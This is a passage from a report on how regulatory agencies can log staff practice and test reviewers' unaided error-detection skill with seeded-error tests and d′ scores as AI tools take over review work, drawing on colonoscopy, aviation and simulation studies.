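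Applicants' use of AI can also reduce the share of work that staff check, simply by increasing the number of submissions. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models this with a formula:

Share checked = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share that software can check, V is the staff time available for checking, κ is the staff time each submission needs, and G is the number of submissions. If software can check 20 percent and staff have half the time they need for the rest, the agency checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent. If submissions double, it checks 40 percent, even though the staff are as busy and as skilled as before. The formula describes only capacity and doesn't predict how many errors get through.

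Reviewers under pressure may also check everything less thoroughly. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan finds that the number of reviews has kept up with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. An agency that counted only completed reviews would miss these changes.

### Producing a draft and judging it

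Gan divides work into execution, which produces a first version of something, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is correct and fit for use. Writing code or calculating an estimate is execution, and auditing or diagnosing is evaluation. Either kind of work can be routine or non-routine. For example, complex surgery is non-routine execution, and comparing a document with a fixed standard is routine evaluation.

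Gan had a language model score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, on a scale from evaluation (low) to execution (high). The model did not see which occupation a task belonged to. The work of financial examiners, who check whether banks follow the rules, leaned relatively heavily toward evaluation. AI could also perform a relatively large share of their tasks, so in this kind of oversight job, AI may take over the judging as well as the drafting.

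Four people then scored a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their average, and predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did. But the people differed from each other by about 24 points out of 100 on a typical task. An agency will therefore get more consistent answers by asking reviewers about specific acts, such as who wrote the draft or whether the reviewer ran a separate calculation, than by asking them to estimate what percentage of their week they spent on evaluation.

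For an oversight agency, execution means the agency's own first pass at a file, since the applicant always writes the application. Different arrangements leave staff with different kinds of practice:

| First pass | Check | What staff practise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Another member of staff | Both |
| Contractor or AI tool | Staff, independently | Judging |
| Staff | AI tool | Producing |
| Contractor or AI tool | AI tool, then a staff signature | Neither |

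An agency that logged only who wrote the first pass could not tell the second row from the fourth, although staff in the second may be checking every file carefully. If it logged only checks, the first two rows would look the same, but a newcomer in the first row gets to make mistakes and have a colleague find them.

Gan's model assumes that people learn to evaluate partly by doing execution work. If so, an agency that automates first drafts could have enough skilled evaluators for years, then run short when its newcomers should have become senior. Gan acknowledges that this prediction is untested. It is still plausible enough to justify recording both execution and evaluation work now, since an agency that waits for proof will have no early records to compare.

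### A minimal work log

A useful log needs only seven entries for each key step in a review, including the file, the date and the reviewer's name.

| Entry | Example from the reactor unit |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the first pass | AI tool summarised the firm's leak analysis |
| What the reviewer checked independently | B ran a separate model before reading the summary's conclusion |
| What changed as a result | B asked the firm to correct one input |
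| What feedback came back | Firm confirmed the error six weeks later |

The second entry should include the order of events because someone who already knows the expected answer may stop looking once they reach it. The fourth entry will often stay blank for months, but without it a reviewer may never find out whether an objection was right. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations record feedback as well as production and checking, but note that such records describe opportunities to learn rather than what anyone learned.

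Staff may also write "checked" when they only skimmed. A log should therefore link to the reviewer's calculation or notes, and a colleague should occasionally open a few of the links. If managers rank reviewers by number of checks, staff will probably choose easy checks, so the totals are better used to plan work than to appraise people.

The reactor unit's log would make its count of 30 independent calculations much more informative by showing who did each one. Suppose B did 22 and A did 8. The unit's average of three per person would not show that eight of its ten members did none. The unit could fix this by sharing the calculations among more of its members, without increasing the number it redoes.

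The log can also help the unit estimate how many errors it missed. Suppose the 30 calculations revealed three errors. If the unit had picked those files at random, its best estimate would be a 10 percent error rate, or about 17 errors in the other 170 files. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 errors to 45. If reviewers had picked the files that looked suspicious, the true number would probably be lower. Choosing some files at random is therefore worthwhile, even if staff choose the rest.

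In aviation, a regulator encouraged practice without measuring it. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Gan and Gan relate that three years later the inspector general found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Other rules do set a minimum. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. These minimums apply to each person, so a colleague's extra practice doesn't count. With a work log, an agency could set a similar minimum for independent checks by its reviewers.

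### When a low share is efficient

A low in-house share may reflect a sensible use of staff time. If redoing a key calculation takes 20 hours, redoing the other 170 would take 3,400 hours, or about a fifth of all the time the unit's staff spend on reviews. If the tool or contractor rarely makes mistakes, staff might catch more errors by spending that time on unusual designs or on events missing from an applicant's list. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that automating routine work in AI research could give people more time for oversight. The FAA also justifies delegation as a way to free its engineers for new and safety-critical questions.

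These are good reasons not to aim for 100 percent. But they concern how well the agency performs now, whereas the in-house share measures how much practice its staff are losing. Staff who lose practice don't necessarily lose skill, because some skills may last for years without use and training can replace some of the practice that routine work provides. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training did. An agency should log such exercises too, or it will overestimate how much practice its staff have lost.

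Some evidence from airline pilots suggests that recent practice matters. Among 126 randomly selected pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach more strongly than total flying experience did. The study was observational, and flying an aircraft is quite different from judging a safety analysis, but the finding gives the reactor unit a reason to look first at the eight members who redid no calculations, however long they have served. If those eight can still find planted errors without the AI tool, the unit can reasonably leave its share at 15 percent.

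## Testing staff without their AI tools

The eight members of the reactor unit who redid no calculations may still be good at finding errors, but the unit can't tell from a work log. It can test them by switching off the AI tool, giving them files with known errors and counting how many they catch. Gan and Gan describe how to run and score such a test. They offer their procedure as a proposal, not a validated standard, but psychologists have used the scoring method since the 1960s, and software engineers have planted faults to check their own tests since the 1970s.

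### The procedure

The agency chooses one class of error, such as applying a formula outside the conditions it was tested under. It specifies when staff would have to catch the error and what information they would still have if the tool failed. A tool may fail because applicants have started submitting a new kind of design. Staff would then have to review unfamiliar files without the tool, so a test on familiar files would overstate how prepared they are.

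Next, the agency assembles cases that the reviewers have never seen. Someone other than the reviewers must establish which cases are faulty. Real errors are usually too rare to fill a test, so the agency plants known errors in files that experts have otherwise verified. The reactor unit could take closed analyses, cut each one down to the pages around a key calculation, and change the formula in some of them. The clean cases need just as much checking, because a reviewer who found a real error in one would be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm.

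Staff judge some cases with their usual tool and others without it. The agency should assign cases at random so that neither set is easier, and hold the unaided session on a day when staff haven't used the tool. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which people who had been told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had never used it. This gap appeared after a single writing session, so an agency that tests staff the same afternoon they use the tool could mistake a temporary effect for a lasting loss of skill.

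The agency also runs the tool alone on the same cases. The three sets of scores correspond roughly to three kinds of oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. Staff scores without the tool show whether staff could take over if it failed (handover), and their scores with it show whether they catch its mistakes (error detection). Comparing all three sets shows whether staff and the tool do better together than either does alone (synergy).

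In every test condition, the tester records the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken. The agency repeats the test at intervals with new cases. If the unit's membership has changed between rounds, the fairest comparison uses only the people who took both, since otherwise the resignation of one skilled member would look like a decline in everyone's skill.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

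The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer also flags. A reviewer who rejected every file would have a perfect hit rate and no skill. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), corrects for this by using both rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent.

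The formula assumes that each file gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Impressions from sound files form one bell curve and those from faulty files form another, further to the right. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′, which measures the distance between the two curves. Someone who can't tell sound files from faulty ones has a d′ of 0.

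Suppose the reactor unit, working without its tool, flags 80 percent of faulty cases and 10 percent of sound ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Two years later it flags 65 percent of faulty cases and still 10 percent of sound ones, so its d′ has fallen to 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67. The table compares this result with two other possible results.

| Unaided result | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
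| First round | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Later: less skill | 65% | 10% | 1.67 |
| Later: more reluctant to object | 65% | 4% | 2.14 |
| Later: quicker to object | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |

An agency that recorded only hits would treat the second and third rows as the same problem. In the third row, staff can tell good files from bad as well as ever but need more convincing before they object, so retraining would do little for them. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, who described pressure to gather more evidence before acting, may have been in that position.

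An agency can also adjust the threshold in an emergency. If reviewers with a d′ of 1.67 accepted false alarms on 25 percent of sound files instead of 10 percent, they would catch about 84 percent of errors instead of 65 percent. Applicants with sound files would have to answer more questions, but that may be acceptable for a few weeks without the tool.

The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. An agency can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are in each judgment, instead of asking only for a yes or no. If the widths differ, Gan and Gan recommend an index that allows for the difference.

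### How many cases a test needs

A fall from 2.12 to 1.67 looks large, but some of it could be chance. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For one round of testing, its square is approximately:

H(1 − H) ÷ (N × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (M × f²)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, N is the number of faulty cases and M is the number of clean ones. The letters h and f stand for the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F).

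With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the variance is 0.020 + 0.029, or about 0.050, in the first round and 0.017 + 0.029, or about 0.046, in the second. The standard error of the drop is the square root of the sum of the two variances, 0.31. The drop is 0.46, or about 1.5 standard errors.

| Cases per round | Standard error of the drop | Size of the drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty, 10 clean | 0.98 | 0.5 |
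| 100 faulty, 100 clean | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 100 faulty, 400 clean | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| 400 faulty, 400 clean | 0.15 | 3.0 |

At 1.5 standard errors, a drop this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 even if nobody's skill had changed. An agency is more likely to miss a real decline. If it acted only on drops of at least two standard errors, it would miss a real decline of this size about 70 percent of the time with 100 clean cases, and about half the time with 400. Adding clean cases helps because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which depends on a handful of wrongly flagged files. Clean cases are also easier to prepare, since nobody has to invent a convincing error for them.

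For the ten-person reactor unit, 200 cases per round means 20 for each reviewer. If each case took two hours, the round would take 400 hours, or 2.5 percent of the unit's annual review time. Testing people with the tool as well would double that. With 400 clean cases, the unaided part alone would take 1,000 hours, which the unit could reasonably decide is too much.

A small agency has several cheaper options. It can combine rounds. Two rounds of 200 cases before a tool arrives and two afterwards would bring the same drop to about 2.1 standard errors, but the agency would wait longer for the answer. It can share cases with regulators in other countries that review similar designs. It can also test only the one or two kinds of error that would do the most harm.

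Ten reviewers should not all read the same 20 cases, although that would save a lot of preparation. One unusually hard case would affect ten of the 200 judgments, and the formula would overstate the certainty of the result.

Individual scores are very uncertain. A reviewer who judges 10 faulty and 10 clean cases and scores a d′ of 2.12 has a standard error of 0.70, so their true d′ could easily be 1.4 or 2.8. Many reviewers will also raise no false alarms on ten clean cases, and d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero because z(0) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a flag to the count and one case to the total before calculating the rate. An extreme result can still be informative, because a reviewer who normally finds 80 percent of such errors would find two or fewer out of ten less than once in 10,000 tests.

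### Lost skill, deference and a worse tool

Poor results with the tool switched on can have at least three causes, each with a different remedy. The staff may have lost skill, they may be deferring to the tool, or the tool may have become worse without anyone noticing.

Gan and Gan's model predicts how well staff should perform with the tool. If staff and tool draw on independent evidence and staff make full use of both, the square of their combined d′ equals the sum of their squared d′ scores. Suppose the tool alone flags 85 percent of faulty cases and 10 percent of sound ones, for a d′ of 2.32. The unit's unaided d′ is 2.12. The squares, 5.37 and 4.51, sum to 9.88, so the combined d′ should be 3.14. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, staff with the tool should catch 97 percent of errors.

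The table shows hit rates in four situations, all with 10 percent false alarms.

| Situation | Staff alone | Tool alone | Predicted together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 80% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| Staff have lost skill | 65% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Staff defer to the tool | 80% | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Tool has worsened | 80% | 60% | 91% | 91% |

When staff lose skill, their hit rate without the tool falls by 15 points, but their hit rate with it falls by only 3. An agency that tested staff only with the tool would almost certainly overlook the change.

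Staff who defer to the tool can still find errors but don't use that ability while the tool is running. With the tool, the reviewers in the third row catch 85 percent of errors, the same as the tool catches by itself, so their review doesn't raise the catch rate. A result below the prediction may also occur because staff and tool overlook the same errors, or because the tool reports only "pass" or "fail" and leaves out how close the decision was. To distinguish deference from these other causes, the agency can look at only the errors the tool missed. If reviewers catch most of those with the tool off and few with it on, they are deferring.

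Gan and Gan cite earlier research in which experts also missed problems that an imperfect aid failed to flag, and in which training and instructions did not prevent this. Changing the order of work may help more. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In *Borrowed or kept?*, participants who had to commit to a position before consulting the AI did not later reason worse than people who had never used it. A reviewer could write down a provisional judgment before opening the tool's report.

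In the last row, the staff are as good as before and the tool seems to run normally, but it now catches far fewer errors. This can happen when applicants change their designs or methods. The agency will notice only if it keeps testing the tool on current cases, because the tool may do as well as ever on last year's files.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest thing to an unaided test of working professionals comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks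 suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others.

In the three months or so before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they did without the tool (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate with the tool on was 25.3 percent, also below the original rate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for patients and doctors.

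The result is hard to interpret because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The team adjusted for age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways. The doctors may also have spent less time on each patient, and the study had no record of inspection times. Haste is a serious alternative explanation, since patent examiners grant more applications when they have less time for each.

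Other details weaken the case for lost skill. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the kind that matters most, was practically the same in both periods. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI. A seeded-error test would avoid much of this uncertainty because the tester knows how many errors each batch contains.

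The study also can't distinguish reduced ability from reduced effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. An agency can partly separate the two by announcing its test. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try hard, so if they still miss the errors, lack of effort is a less likely explanation.

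Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure they have inspected the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve what people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. The Polish team, in a reply printed alongside, called its study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

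A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

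| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Their rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's figure. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

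The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, an agency's reviewers could do badly in the first days of a long outage but recover later.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it seems. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, close to the Polish estimate. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for the result to show how reliance affects skill.

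Okumura and colleagues followed doctors who did examinations both with and without AI over three years. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they report that detection held up without evidence of deskilling, and that doctors who were already good at finding growths kept their improved performance when the AI was off. The authors urge caution, however, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the tool.

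### Pilots, programmers and students

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flying also requires. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them. Reviewers' work is almost entirely cognitive, so these findings suggest that their skills would fade relatively quickly without practice.

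Even physical flying skill seems to depend on recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found this in a study of 126 pilots, as did Ebbatson and colleagues in earlier simulator tests. Neither study assigned practice at random, so pilots who enjoy flying by hand may have been both better at it and more likely to do it.

Trials that assign AI at random have mostly studied people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar software library. The outcome seemed to depend partly on how they used the AI. The experiment is evidence that AI can hinder people from acquiring a skill, but it provides little evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

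School mathematics shows the same gap between assisted and unaided results. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 during practice. Those students did 48 percent better in practice than students without it, but 17 percent worse in later exams taken without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that the students using GPT-4 were learning more.

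Shorter experiments suggest some of the effect comes from people giving up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used it did worse and were less persistent. Like *Borrowed or kept?*, this experiment measured people within minutes, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

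The way people use the tool seems to matter more than how often they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help did worse after they lost it, but the amount of independent reasoning they had kept doing predicted their later skill better than the number of times they had asked for help. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised suturing while AI software showed them an expert's movements, and they outperformed a control group on six measures in a final test without it. They may have kept the skill because they still did every stitch themselves.

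*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of a task much closer to a reviewer's, in which people judged over several weeks whether claims were true. AI help raised their accuracy immediately, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined from week to week. The paper also cites work by Karny and colleagues that found no loss of skill after AI assistance.

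None of these studies tested people who review safety analyses or drug applications, and their results conflict too much for an agency to predict how its own tool will affect its staff's skills. An agency with dozens of inspection teams could find out while it introduces the tool, though a single unit of ten people would be too small. Gan and Gan propose giving the tool to teams in random order and testing every team before and after. Partway through, some teams would have had the tool for a year and others not at all, so a general change such as a heavier caseload would affect both groups.

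### Rules that already require practice and tests

Some regulators have for years required tests of this kind for the people they license, rather than their own staff. The NRC requires reactor operators to take an operating test every year, in addition to working a minimum number of shifts. Operators must also practise specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. A simulated event works much like a seeded error, because the examiner knows what has gone wrong and checks whether the operator notices.

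Gan and Gan suggest that organisations copy three parts of these rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors staff need to catch, not on hours. The reactor unit would therefore need to find out how many independent calculations a year keep a reviewer's score steady, and the number may differ between boiling formulas and metal fatigue.

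Aviation shows the difference between counting practice and testing skill. A pilot can satisfy the 90-day rule on take-offs and landings without showing how well they can fly a difficult approach by hand. The FAA had encouraged more manual flying because manual handling errors had increased, but the inspector general's 2016 audit found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to monitor automation could still fly proficiently by hand. The FAA also could not say how often these pilots flew by hand, so it had no measure of either their practice or their skill.

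Airport security seeds errors into screeners' ordinary work. Screening software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then immediately sees a message that the image was artificial, whether or not they spotted it. The airport learns how often its screeners detect such items when they aren't expecting a test.

A regulator would have trouble copying the baggage-screening test exactly, because a screener sees a great many bags in a shift, while a reviewer may spend weeks on one file. A planted error could also do real harm if it stayed in a live safety analysis after the test. The reactor unit could plant errors in its own AI tool's summary rather than in the firm's application. Someone outside the review would keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remained before the unit reached its decision.

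### If the AI is always available

Few people worry that engineers have become slow at long division, because engineers always have a calculator. The same could be true of a reviewer's AI tool if it were as reliable as a calculator and did the whole job. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no unaided skill if it has a second, independent check, or if it can safely postpone decisions until the tool is back. A nuclear regulator, for example, can often postpone a licensing decision.

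Postponing decisions helps only when someone knows the tool has failed. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the tool was available every day but caught only 60 percent of errors instead of 85. Unaided skill is also useful when the tool works well, because it raised the unit's hit rate from 85 to 97 percent. And some decisions can't wait. In Kelsey's time, drug applications were approved automatically if the agency didn't act by a deadline.

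### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

A test with seeded errors measures how well staff find the kinds of error it includes, but not whether they would find other kinds. An agency can cover more kinds by copying errors that reviewers caught or missed in real files, and by having someone outside the unit add new ones each year. Some cases should omit something, such as a harmful event from the firm's list, because changing a number in a formula tests only whether reviewers can spot errors in what is on the page.

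Errors are also much more common in a seeded test than in real work. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, partly because they become less willing to say they have found one. A unit that catches 80 percent of errors when half the cases are faulty may therefore catch a smaller share when one in ten is. Using 400 clean cases for every 100 faulty ones makes the test more realistic as well as more precise. Even so, the score is more reliable for comparing one year with another than for estimating how many real errors get through.

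The agency can use the randomly chosen files that staff recheck to check whether reviewers who do well on planted errors also find more real ones. If they do, the test is measuring something useful. If they don't, the agency needs different planted errors.

### Staff who resent being tested

Unlike pilots and reactor operators, most reviewers do not enter the job knowing that they will have to pass regular tests. Some will see a test as an accusation or as a first step towards replacing them with the tool. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about workplace surveillance also applies, especially to errors planted in live work without notice.

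With only 20 cases each, a ranking of ten reviewers by d′ would mostly reflect luck, so it would be unfair to base pay or promotion on it. An agency can publish the unit's score and show individual results only to the reviewer and whoever arranges training. It can also go through the answers with everyone afterwards, so that the test gives them some of the practice they have lost by using the tool.

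However, the agency can't keep individual results entirely private. It needs to know who can still catch each kind of error, and if B misses nine out of ten planted test-rig errors, it has to stop relying on B for that judgment. It is better to agree before the first test on who will see such a result and what will happen next. For most reviewers, the next step should be supervised practice, as it is for a reactor operator who has worked too few shifts.

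## Setting warning levels that leave time to act

Supervised practice takes time to work, and skill may keep fading in the meantime. An agency that sets its warning level at the lowest skill it can accept will therefore spend the training period below that minimum. The warning level has to be higher than the minimum, by a margin that depends on how fast skill fades and how long training takes.

### The reserve rule

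Gan and Gan calculate the margin from two quantities. The survival rate, q, is the fraction of unaided skill that remains after one period without new practice or training. The training lag, L, is the number of periods before newly started training adds usable skill. A period can be any fixed length, such as six months.

Suppose an agency needs a skill of 1, on some scale, to work safely without its tool. Skill survives at q = 0.9, and L = 4. The tool fails, and the agency starts training at once. For four periods, staff have to decide cases with the skill they already have. If they start at 1, they have 0.9 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth period, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372. In general:

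Skill needed when the tool fails = requirement ÷ q^(L−1)

The exponent is L − 1 because staff make the first period's decisions before any skill has faded.

The same figure, 1.372, can serve as a warning level while the tool is still running. If an agency's skill starts at 1.8 and it gets no new practice, its skill falls to 1.372 after about 2.6 periods and to 1 after about 5.6. If the agency starts training at 1.372, the new skill arrives in time. If it waits until its skill reaches 1, it starts three periods later, and its skill drops to 0.73 before the training helps.

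The agency learns its skill level only when it runs a test, so its warning level needs a little more margin. With one test per period, it would measure 1.46 after two periods and 1.31 after three, when it would already be late to act. Allowing for one more period of fading raises the warning level to 1 ÷ q^L, or 1.524, so the second test triggers the warning.

The required reserve grows quickly when skill fades fast or training is slow. The table gives it as a multiple of the requirement.

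| Survival rate per period | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

For the Hanford overseers who need ten years to qualify, a 10 percent yearly loss would imply a reserve of about 2.6 times the requirement. Hardly any agency could afford that. But Gan and Gan's full formula also counts training already under way. If trainees add 0.1 in every period, an agency with a skill of exactly 1 loses 0.1, gains 0.1 and needs no extra reserve. A steady intake of trainees can therefore replace a large stock of spare skill, provided they started before the tool failed. In the formula, q falls when trained staff leave, and experienced hires count as new skill when they arrive.

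### A warning level for the reactor unit

To use the rule, an agency needs a scale on which amounts of skill can be added. Gan and Gan use the square of d′, minus the squared d′ of people without the specialist training. The reactor unit's d′ in its first unaided test was 2.12, which squares to 4.51. If engineers from outside the specialty would score 0.25 on the squared scale, the unit's skill is 4.26.

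Suppose the unit decides that it must always be able to catch 60 percent of errors without the tool, while still raising false alarms on 10 percent of sound files. With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the warning level is 69 percent.

| | Errors caught | d′ | Skill above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80% | 2.12 | 4.26 |
| Warning level | 69% | 1.77 | 2.89 |
| Test two years later | 65% | 1.67 | 2.53 |
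| Minimum | 60% | 1.53 | 2.11 |

The unit is still above its minimum at the second test, so an alarm set at 60 percent would not go off. The unit should already have started training under the reserve rule.

### Why a better tool can leave less skill in reserve

Agencies may let the reserve run down even if they understand all this. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that chooses how much practice and training to pay for. They ran the simulation with three tools of different quality, each of which worked for a long time and then failed.

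| Tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the tool | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest tool, staff catch nearly every error until the tool fails. They then catch little more than the 12.6 percent that people with no specialist training would catch. Human skill is no longer worth maintaining because it prevents very few additional errors on an ordinary day, when the tool already catches almost all of them. The simulated organisation lets skill decline even though it foresees the loss and bears the full harm of every error it misses.

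Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest tool misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest tool. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent with the weakest tool. An agency that looked only at its average would sensibly buy the strongest tool and might never notice that it had become more vulnerable to outages.

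All these figures are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the settings for illustration instead of estimating them from a real organisation. The main assumptions are:

- Skill fades by 15 percent per period without practice or training.
- The tool is down a fifth of the time, and an outage in one period has an 88 percent chance of continuing into the next.
- A failed tool gives no information, and everyone knows that it has failed.
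- Staff and tool draw on independent evidence, so human skill catches extra errors even while the tool works.
- New training takes effect in the next period.

The assumption about training makes the recovery look much too easy for most regulators. If reviewers took four periods to train, the 21.5 percent figure would not start to improve until the fifth. The link between better tools and lower skill also depends on the false alarm rate the organisation tolerates, which the simulation sets at 5 percent. Below about 2.3 percent, a better tool can make human skill more valuable over part of the range, though not when the tool already catches at least half of errors with little human help.

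Gan and Gan also assume that an organisation bears all the harm from accidents it fails to prevent, which is probably unrealistic for oversight agencies because they rarely do. When the organisation with the middle tool bore only 30 percent of the harm, its detection at the start of an outage fell from 50 to 23 percent. A rule requiring at least 50 percent detection in any outage would correct this. For an organisation that bears all the harm, the rule adds nothing to costs with the two weaker tools and about 15 percent with the strongest.

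Related models suggest that skill also becomes harder to maintain as tools improve. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that people are most useful at the limits of what AI can do, and that they meet those limits less often as AI takes over more of the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the share of cases people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

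Share = γ ÷ (φ × π + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which people forget, φ is the rate at which they learn from a case where the tool fails, and π is the fraction of cases where it fails. The paper's calibration gives 75 percent for auditors and 92 percent for radiologists. If the tool failed half as often, the auditors' share would rise to 86 percent.

Few agencies would accept shares that high, but they may not have to, because the formula assumes that people learn only from the tool's failures. If they also learn something from checking correct output, the share is lower. It still rises as the tool improves, unless people learn as much from correct output as from failures. Practice files with planted errors should help more, because the trainer decides how many files are faulty.

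### Estimating the survival rate and the training lag

An agency can estimate q by testing the same people more than once and recording what they practised in between. This is simplest for a group who did almost no unaided work between two tests, like the eight reactor reviewers who redid no calculations. For other groups, Gan and Gan propose a regression that predicts each score from the previous score and the practice and training recorded since. The coefficient on the previous score is the survival rate, and the other coefficients measure how much skill each kind of practice adds.

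A simple regression makes skill seem to fade faster than it does, because someone who scores well by luck will usually do worse next time, which looks like forgetting. Analysts can fix this by splitting each test's cases into two random halves and using the score on one half to correct for luck in the other.

The reactor unit's skill fell from 4.26 to 2.53 in two years, so 59 percent remained. If a period is six months, that is four periods, and the fourth root of 0.59 gives q = 0.88. This is close to the assumed 0.9, but each test had only 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.74 to above 1, which would mean no loss. The warning level would be 85 percent of errors caught if q were 0.74, and the 60 percent minimum itself if there were no loss. Two tests are too few to set a warning level. The unit needs more rounds of testing, or results pooled with other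 regulators that do similar reviews, and until it has them it should assume that skill fades fairly quickly.

Estimating L is easier, because training records show how long past trainees took to become competent. Gan and Gan note that this estimate is cautious, since trainees can be somewhat useful before they fully qualify. If the agency would have to recruit the trainees first, it should add the hiring time. It may also need two values of L, because an experienced reviewer who is out of practice will probably recover faster than a newcomer can learn.

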